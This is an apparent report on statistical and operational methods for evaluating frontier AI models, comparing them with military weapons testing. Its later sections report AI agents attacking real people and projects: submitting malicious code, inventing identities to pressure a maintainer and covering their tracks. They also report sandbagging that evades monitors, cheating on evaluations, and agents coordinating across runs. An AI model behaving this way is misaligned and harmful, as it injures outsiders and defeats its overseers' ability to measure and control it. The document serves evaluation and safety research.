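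The cross-entropy method uses the failures it finds to adjust what it samples, so a round with no failures gives it no basis for adjustment. For combinations of model and problem with no failures in a million runs, Kim and colleagues could report only an ordinary upper bound on the failure rate of 5.3 in a million. The same limit applies when an evaluator looks for a capability that a model has never shown.

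Importance sampling can also give a badly wrong estimate if testers overlook a kind of failure. In the example with 1,000 kinds of request, suppose another kind fails 10% of the time, so the true overall rate is 11 in 100,000. The tester's ordinary runs include only about five requests of this kind, and 61% of the time none of them fails. She then reports a rate of about one in 100,000, eleven times too low, with the same 14% standard error. If one fails, it has a weight of 2, a thousand times that of the other failures, and her estimate jumps to 21 in 100,000. Her method is correct on average, but the standard error does not show how wrong a single estimate can be.

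### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Sometimes the rare event is an unusual answer to an ordinary question. To estimate how often this happens, Angell and colleagues use *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, to make the model give harmful answers more often. They compare how likely the original and altered models are to write each answer. If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

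The estimates also depend heavily on wording. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the question in 25 ways without trying to trick Llama, and the estimate for one version was 28%. Even a very precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from someone who can rephrase it.

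*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. In the simplest tests, the event was the appearance of particular word fragments. For probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

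Long answers make this kind of importance sampling much harder because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its word fragments. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% on every fragment, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-fragment answer is about 190 million. An agent that works for hours produces far more text than that.

The altered model may also produce the event in ways the original rarely would, and seldom in the ways the original normally would. Answers of the second kind would have very large weights, but so few appear in the sample that the estimate looks stable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

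In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a second one, repeatedly shifting their sampling toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. This helps only if they can tell which partial answers are likely to end that way. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that estimators for the rarest events can be systematically biased or collapse to zero, and a developer could easily mistake a zero estimate for evidence that the model is safe.

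### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from more common ones in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behavior of interest. Then they look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts.

In their model, if the highest probability among n prompts is written as 10⁻ᵏ, every tenfold increase in n multiplies k by the same fraction. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works one time in a million (k = 6) and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (k = 4). The fraction is then two-thirds, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a k of about 2.67 and work about one time in 460. The worst in 100,000 should work about one time in 60.

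Jones and colleagues forecast by converting each probability p to −log(−log p), plotting the ten highest values against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extending a straight line through them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The maxima of many kinds of data tend toward one of three standard distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line.

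They tested the method on prompts asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 500,000. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or a keyword in it. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the converted probabilities, not just the highest ten.

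| What they forecast | Typical error, ten highest values | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

Fitting only the worst prompts clearly works better, but a factor of 47 is still a large error. The typical error for the worst prompt fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 evaluation prompts to about 22 with 1,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

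The forecasts were much better when Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. Forecasts for the worst prompt were then typically off by a factor of 1.5, perhaps because these probabilities were larger and a few hundred samples were enough to measure them.

In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the evaluations. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line another three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold but have no data at that scale. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case successfully, but they randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 questions between evaluation and deployment, so the deployment prompts were similar to the evaluation prompts.

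A fitted tail can fail completely if the rare event has a different cause from the common ones. In the example above, suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual trick that works 90% of the time. A set of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including it, so the evaluator will almost certainly fit her line to ordinary prompts and predict that the worst of 100,000 will work one time in 60. But those 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including the trick. Similarly, engineers can learn little from a century of spring floods about the flood that would follow a dam failure.

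Extrapolation is more useful where a wrong forecast does little harm. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether a red team with a fixed budget should generate many prompts with a cheaper model or fewer with a better one. The choice was right 63% of the time, and 79% when the options differed by more than a factor of 100. Always picking the option that was more often right would have been correct 54% of the time.

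### Accelerated testing

Defense and industrial engineers often can't wait for a part to fail in normal use, so they raise the stress on it and calculate back. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*. The *acceleration factor* is the part's life under normal conditions divided by its life under stress. For heat, engineers often use the Arrhenius model, in which the chemical reaction that wears out the part has the rate

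r = A exp(−E/kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Engineers estimate the constants A and E from tests at several temperatures.

Suppose E is 0.7 electronvolts for a chip that normally runs at 55°C, and engineers test it at 125°C. The acceleration factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing represent almost nine years of use. If E is actually 0.5, the factor is only 22 and the same test represents about two and a half years. If chips in the field mostly fail from vibration, the heat test may not reveal the problem.

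In its July 2013 memo, DOT&E classifies accelerated life tests as extrapolation, which it considers riskier than predicting performance within the range of tested conditions. Gilmore warns that design of experiments offers no "magical" way to predict performance in untested regions. He wants testers to validate their models with live data from the full range of operational conditions. When an event is too rare to observe, evaluators can validate a model only against similar events that are more common.

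It isn't clear what would speed up failures in a language model the way heat does in hardware. Zheng and colleagues discuss running AI systems at a higher rate, inserting errors into their inputs and attacking them with adversarial inputs. Running a model faster saves time but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, because its weights don't wear out. Saving time can be enough for a system that normally receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month but can be tested on one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from a million years to 16 days. They caution that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

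Adversarial inputs cause more failures, but nobody has an equivalent of the Arrhenius equation for converting the failure rate under attack into the rate in ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software in general has a suitable measure of stress. Software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events, and a small change in the input can change the output abruptly.

Removing hints might work better for capabilities. Suppose a model completes a hard task 50% of the time with three hints, 10% with two and 2% with one. Each hint removed divides the success rate by five, so the trend predicts 0.4% with no hints. But the true rate could be zero if the last hint supplies an idea the model would never have on its own, or higher than 0.4% if the hints distract it from an easier method. Evaluators could test whether the trend holds on easier tasks that the model sometimes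 completes without hints, although the hard task might not follow the same pattern.

Activation steering is probably the closest counterpart to heat. Evaluators can increase its strength gradually, and they don't need to assume a formula for converting the results back, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. They can therefore calculate exactly how much less likely the unsteered model was to write each sampled answer. But this requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often don't have, and the result applies only to the prompts they tried.

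## Does the test represent the real attacker and the real model?

Every calculation so far describes the model as an evaluator tested it. A real attacker may have more skill or money than she did, and the model may behave differently after the test. Running more trials of the same kind fixes neither problem. Weapons testers know the first problem well, because real enemies don't take part in their tests.

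### Standing in for the enemy

Testing a ship's defenses requires attacking the ship, so testers use stand-ins for the enemy, such as drones that fly like enemy missiles, transmitters that imitate enemy radars, and troops who play the enemy (the *opposing force*). They call this *threat representation*. The ship's defenses will look better than they are if a drone flies higher or slower than the missile it imitates, or if the opposing force has the right jammers but only a week's practice with them.

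DOT&E (2012) tells program offices in its guidebook for test plans to summarize the threats a system will face and to cite threat documents that the Defense Intelligence Agency or another part of the department has validated. Program offices also have to list threat representation among the resources a test needs, along with test sites and targets, and to identify early whether the test requires developing a new threat simulator.

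Testers also validate the stand-ins. They compare each one with the best intelligence about the real threat, list the differences and judge which way each difference biases the result. Suppose a drone shows up on radar more clearly than the missile it imitates. If the ship fails to shoot down the drone, that is strong evidence against the ship's defenses, because the real missile would be harder to hit. If the ship succeeds, the testers learn much less.

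In a dangerous capability evaluation, the evaluator plays the enemy and the model is the enemy's weapon. The evaluator's prompts, software, budget and patience make up the threat representation. If an unskilled evaluator gets a working exploit out of the model, a skilled attacker presumably can too, but the evaluator's failure doesn't show what a skilled attacker would have achieved.

### Elicitation as threat representation

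Good elicitation in a capability evaluation corresponds to a good opposing force in an operational test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2025, covers techniques such as prompting a model to plan, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticize one another. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have.

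AISI wants each experiment to have a baseline and a pilot study, and wants researchers to find and fix egregious failures, such as an agent that never manages to use its tools. Its researchers also report techniques that didn't help, so that the next team doesn't waste time on them.

AISI also uses elicitation to imitate particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A developer could report one score for a novice with a chat window and another for a criminal group with agent software and $10,000 to spend. The laboratory trial with 153 novices represented one kind of attacker and provides little evidence about the others.

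Evaluators need something like the validation step. They could give an outside team the same model and task and see whether that team gets better results. If it does, the evaluators' own failures weren't good evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

### Why a score is a lower bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what a system can do, because one genuine success is enough to show a capability. A failure doesn't give an upper bound, since the system might have succeeded with better elicitation.

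Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn this into a small model. They rank dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the system's true level is y\* and the tests have sensitivity r(u) at level u, the chance that the estimate is no higher than y is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y\*

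Suppose a model's true level is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a developer has promised to act at 7.5. With a sensitivity of 2 everywhere, the estimate is half a level too low on average, and the tests detect that the model has crossed 7.5 63% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate is about two levels too low on average, and the tests detect the crossing only 22% of the time.

The worst case is a set of tests that works well up to some level but includes none above it. If the sensitivity is 2 up to level 5 and zero beyond, the estimate cannot exceed 5, and the average shortfall is 3.5 levels. When the next model reaches level 9, the shortfall grows to 4.5, but the evaluator sees no change.

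A single scale of danger is crude, since one AI system may be better at chemistry and another at hacking. The single-scale model also assumes that no system passes a test above its true level, which isn't quite safe. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent finds the answer in the test software, its success doesn't set a lower bound on its hacking skill, so evaluators have to check how it succeeded before counting the success.

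### What larger budgets uncover

The best recent measurements of an elicitation gap come from varying the number of tokens an agent may use. Evaluators cap this number to save money, and the cap used to matter little because older agents got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes experiments that AISI and Irregular each ran on their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and agents needed more than 10 million to solve about 8% of its tasks even once.

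The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so the model should reach about 35% at 100 million. A developer who tested it only at 2 million tokens would report a sixth of the success rate an attacker could get with 50 million.

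In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing outside hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without it. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a summary replaced older parts of its work when its memory filled up. They also used AISI's data on two cyber benchmarks, where the caps were 50 million and 100 million tokens.

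Larger compute budgets helped greatly on the cyber tasks, hard mathematics and command-line tasks. They helped much less on medical questions, where every model stopped improving within the usual budget, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. Checking is much harder when growing a virus than when hacking, so these gains may not carry over to biology.

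AISI also estimated how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |

The cap also distorts forecasts. For models released over the past year, the trend in these task lengths was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Someone who kept the old cap to keep scores comparable would underestimate both the newest model's capabilities and the speed of progress.

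McFadyen and colleagues chose simple techniques that work on any benchmark, so even their best scores are lower bounds. Attackers can also train a model further, as Wei and colleagues did, or use an older one. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a safe result for a new model doesn't rule out that an older one would serve an attacker better.

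With a budget of 50 million tokens each, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 runs without a success, which would cost about $3,000 for one task and more than $200,000 for all 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite. A small token cap would make the 299 runs less expensive, but they would then rule out a 1% rate only for attackers who give up early.

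### Is it the same model?

DOT&E also asks program offices to identify any differences between the tested system and the one troops will receive, and to describe how they affect the mission. Testers must record the exact configuration that produced each piece of data. AI evaluators need such records just as much, because one name can cover several models.

AISI, for example, tested two versions of Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. On the corporate network, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older version. The model had changed between the two results, though luck may also have contributed to the improvement. Readers who saw only the name might have thought both results came from the same version.

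The tested model can also be weaker than the released one. Anthropic suspects this is true of the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. An evaluator who must use such a version should run it and the released model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty and report the difference in performance.

### Running a positive control

Evaluators can measure how good their elicitation is by trying it on a model they know is capable. One team takes a model with a known score and makes it perform badly on purpose. A second team, which doesn't know the score, runs its usual evaluation and tries to restore the model's performance. The second team should also receive some unaltered models, so it can't assume every low score is fake.

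The result is a recovery rate, the share of the hidden performance that the evaluators got back:

(score they reached − score before elicitation) / (known score − score before elicitation)

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks, the first team lowers this to 10%, and the evaluators bring it back up to 45%. They have recovered 35 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 70%, but if the developer's threshold is 50%, they have still declared a dangerous model safe. How strongly a clean record suggests that a model is safe therefore depends on the evaluators' hit rate, meaning how often they would get a capable model over the threshold.

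In December 2025, AISI published the results of one such exercise, an "auditing game" for ten methods of detecting *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance in a test).

Evaluators who recover performance by training the model on similar tasks have to rule out that they taught it something new. They can check by giving the same training to a model that never had the capability. If that model improves just as much, the training created the skill, and the improvement is no evidence that the original model was hiding anything. The result is still worth knowing, because an attacker with the same data could create the skill too.

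A simpler positive control, which needs no hidden capability, is to take a model that succeeds with a large budget and rerun it under the limits of the ordinary test. In AISI's tests, no model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded only failures for Mythos Preview, giving a hit rate of about zero for this capability.

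Positive controls also catch broken tasks. In one AISI evaluation in July 2026, a mistake in the instructions led agents in some runs to conclude that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Testing the task first on a capable person or model that had the correct solution would have revealed the mistake. AISI now checks that agents can solve its tasks by the intended route.

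A model that sandbags on its own initiative may do so differently from one that researchers have altered to sandbag, so a high recovery rate in the exercise doesn't guarantee one in practice. This concern is no longer purely theoretical, because Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

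### When the model recognizes the test

A helmet stops a bullet equally well whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may act differently if it recognizes a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. If the model does act differently, its test results may not show how it behaves outside tests, which is what the public needs to know.

Suppose an agent would attack an outsider's computer in 20% of real tasks but in only 2% of tasks that it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes three quarters of them. The evaluator will measure a rate of

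0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%

With 100 independent runs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 runs it shrinks to half a point, and the evaluator can report that the rate is between 6% and 7%. More runs reduce the random error but not the bias, which is still 13.5 points because the real rate is 20%.

The best independent measurements from 2026 are in AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put eight models into 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a specified target. Another model invented the results of every command, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. They also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the command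 results were fake.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model that thinks its environment is fake may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, so the 32% for GPT-6 Astra could be too high. A model that suspects a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, may behave better than usual, which would make its rate too low. Järviniemi and colleagues checked separately for suspicion of an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less or not at all, raised it far more often.

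Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. The two zeros in the table are also open to doubt, for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but it may have recognized what the researchers were looking for. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might attack where attacking is easier.

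Awareness of being tested is hard to measure. Mythos 5 raised the idea that it was in an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterward what the evaluation was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% figure leaves out suspicions the model didn't write down, and the 45% figure probably includes guesses it made only because it was asked.

An evaluator can make a rough correction by counting only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. If a model never attacked in 300 runs but suspected a test in 270 of them, 30 runs remain, and the 95% upper bound on its attack rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. That bound is still too low if the model had unstated suspicions in some of the 30 runs, but it is better supported than 1%.

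Hiding the test is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's countermeasures. The agent was in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that separates an agent from other computers.

Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed a real incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked an open-source project, adding as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. It still kept attacking in every replay, so a questionnaire about its intentions would have given nearly the opposite of the right answer.

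The model also had poor reasons for treating people as simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even when a model has written that the situation is fake.

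### The July 2026 test

The incident behind those replays shows that realistic testing can carry risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both choices were standard practice and represented the threat well.

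In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

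*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21%. The Wilson interval, which assumes independent runs, is 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger because the open internet connected runs that the evaluators thought were separate. One agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

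This behavior began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed it on July 28, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran. It had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction. Adding one is easy and helps, but evaluators can't rely on it to contain the agents. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the replay, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

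A test's isolation from the outside world can also fail without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models were told during an evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records and found three of the cases. The fourth was in records left out of that search.

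### Containment and realism

Weapons testers have a similar conflict between safety and realism, and they handle it with range safety. They clear people out of the area where a missile could come down, often replace the warhead with an inert one, and may fit a device that destroys the missile if it leaves its planned path. These precautions usually reduce realism only slightly, because the missile flies the same way over an empty sea as over a crowded one, and testers can set off the warhead separately on the ground.

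An AI agent is harder than a missile to test both safely and realistically, for two reasons. Engineers can calculate how far a missile can fly, but an agent with an open internet connection can reach almost any computer in the world. The agent can also notice the precautions. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI describes testing the model before its release in a fully simulated environment. This kept the public safe, but the model stated in 89% of the simulated runs that the results were fake, which makes them doubtful evidence of how it behaves in the real world.

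AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring of runs, and reviewed its test design. By October 1 it could resume most of its work. AISI (2026) writes that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This seems clearly right, because an evaluator who runs a test partly to find out how a model behaves can't rely on its good behavior to make the test safe.

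Evaluators can contain an agent without cutting off all its access. They can install common tools in advance, supply local copies of software libraries and public websites, and let the agent read more than it can change. An agent that can look up a published flaw but can't post a message can still do much of what a hacker does on the internet. Live monitoring can stop a run that goes wrong, somewhat like the device that destroys a stray missile, but it has to act before the agent does something irreversible.

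Testing on a closed network still loses some realism. The agent can't contact real people, so the test can't show whether it could deceive them, and a clean record is no evidence about attacks that begin with a convincing email. Evaluators can test deception separately with consenting volunteers, just as weapons testers set off the warhead on the ground. If they don't, they should report it as untested.

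## Which assumptions of operational testing fail for frontier models?

An evaluator who has contained an agent and watched every run still has to argue that her results will hold after the test. Weapons testers can often support that argument with facts about hardware. A missile that hits at 5 and 7 kilometers will probably hit at 6, and troops receive missiles built to the same design as those tested. Defense testers doubt that they can make such inferences about AI systems.

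### What the Pentagon's rules leave out

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets out DOT&E's procedures for AI. They mainly cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". They don't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E promises to update the manual when test procedures for these systems mature. Frontier language models are generative, and developers also train them with reinforcement learning, so the manual's current procedures don't apply to them for both reasons.

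In July 2026, the renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed no changes to the 2024 manual. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, Pentagon officials planned to revise their weapons testing policies, but the recommendation behind that plan concerns consulting testers earlier, not generative AI. Meanwhile, the military has begun using generative AI. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that people had built 100,000 AI agents within two weeks. Many of these are probably office tools that would never need an operational test.

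### A test set the developer never sees

The DOT&E manual's division of data into four sets would transfer well to frontier models. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another, and share a third with testers so that both measure the model in the same way. The fourth, the *independent test set*, has no items in common with the others, and testers never give it to the developers. It includes both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and testers add to it over time.

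For a weapon, the main worry is that developers will train on the test and make the system look better than it is. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a leak can distort the result in either direction. A model that has seen the answers looks too capable, but a developer who knows the questions can also make the model look less capable by removing exactly those topics from the training data. Suppose a model answers 20% of 200 known virology questions correctly, but 50% of 200 similar questions that the developer has never seen. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator who used only the known questions would have reported 20% and underestimated the model's capability.

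Keeping questions hidden is harder for AI evaluators than for the military. An outside evaluator usually sends her questions to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer could read them in its logs after the first use. She needs a firm agreement that the developer won't keep them, a copy of the model on somebody else's computers, or new questions each time. She should also report totals rather than results for each question, since a developer could use those results to fix only the wrong answers.

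### When nearby conditions give different results

Before the manual existed, the Air Force asked the National Academies how to test AI. The resulting study, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the Air Force had relied on improvised methods and that DOT&E had published no formal guidance for AI. It also found no clear line between developmental and operational testing, because developers keep changing AI systems after the military starts using them.

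The National Academies chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. A model trained without any images from freezing weather may be wrong about a snowy scene and give no sign of it. Attackers can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and the chapter calls testing every possible trigger intractable. It suggests monitoring the system in use and planting a trigger on purpose to check that the monitor works. AI evaluators could use the same kind of positive control.

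In design of experiments, testers run a limited number of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a tiny change in the input can completely change the output of many machine learning systems, so these methods tend to make the systems look more predictable than they are. Aircraft behavior also changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but engineers can use physics to predict where. Even the V-22's dangerous boundary was close to where engineers had predicted. Nobody has a theory that predicts where a language model's behavior will change.

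The department therefore tells testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Design of experiments may still work for the average. For the worst case, testers should use red-teaming in which each result determines what they try next. This matches the distinction between estimating performance in ordinary use and searching for an attacker's best method.

The smoothness assumption still holds for some factors, such as token budget. In AISI's hacking tests, success rates rose steadily as the token budget doubled, so an evaluator could reasonably estimate the result at 10 million tokens from results at 2 million and 50 million. The evaluator couldn't interpolate between two wordings of a request in this way, because a third wording that seems to lie between them may work when neither of the others does.

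The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. It also describes crews working out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which engineers had designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Attackers could similarly use a model in ways that no evaluator tested.

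The autonomous systems guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act, and the earlier guidebook defers most of the detail on generative AI to later editions. Testers of a language model that advises a commander therefore get little specific guidance from either guidebook, and none from DOT&E's manual.

### Eight assumptions

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon can keep such a promise with existing methods.

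One study collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. It identified what each practice assumes about the system under test and sorted the results into eight assumptions in four groups. It argues that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behavior falls into classes that a sample can represent | It puts together actions nobody listed |
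| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It decides what to look up |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are fixed | It gains tools or helper agents after the test |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early differences grow over a long run, and memory can link runs |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the software stays the same |
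| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities or drifts from its goal |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other messages that nobody specified |
| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in | It acts too fast or too opaquely |

Richard and colleagues divide the case for a system into claims, evidence and an argument connecting the two. They think the argument fails, but they don't conclude that the tests produce bad data. A tester can complete every required run and still have no good reason to expect the same behavior in the field.

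The study covers only public documents and mostly infers the weaknesses from how agents and methods work, without testing them on military systems. The table is therefore best read as a list of assumptions to check for each system, since an agent without memory or internet access breaks fewer of them than one with both.

### Specifiability: what could the agent do?

Richard and colleagues describe a system that proposes moving military units. It could propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, or moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both actions are classed as "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples one case from that class might choose the harmless one.

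AISI's July 2026 evaluation had the same problem. AISI could describe the simulated networks and assigned targets, but because the agents had open internet access, nobody could have listed everything they might read or do. For example, no factor in the test had a level for inventing people to put pressure on a software maintainer.

An evaluator can still defend a claim about a stated environment, for example that an agent with a compiler, a debugger and no internet access failed to break into a particular type of server in 299 independent runs. Richard and colleagues call this a bounded mission envelope. They also want testers to judge the agent's whole sequence of actions, not just its final answer, which would expose successes obtained by cheating.

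Reading thousands of long records takes so much time that evaluators often have another AI model grade them. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, increased such a grader's false positives by up to 90%. Evaluators should therefore check the grader against human judgments before they rely on it.

Evaluators can also enforce some limits with ordinary software. If a program blocks every connection to an address outside the test, the evaluator only has to show that the block works, which is much easier than predicting what the agent will try.

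### Stability: is it still the same agent?

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking into a server on its first attempt, and its notes from each failure add another 0.1 percentage points. It has a 27% chance of failing all of its first 50 attempts. If it did, an evaluator who treated these as independent trials of an unchanging system would report a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% on its success rate. If the agent kept failing, its chance of success on the hundredth attempt would be 10%.

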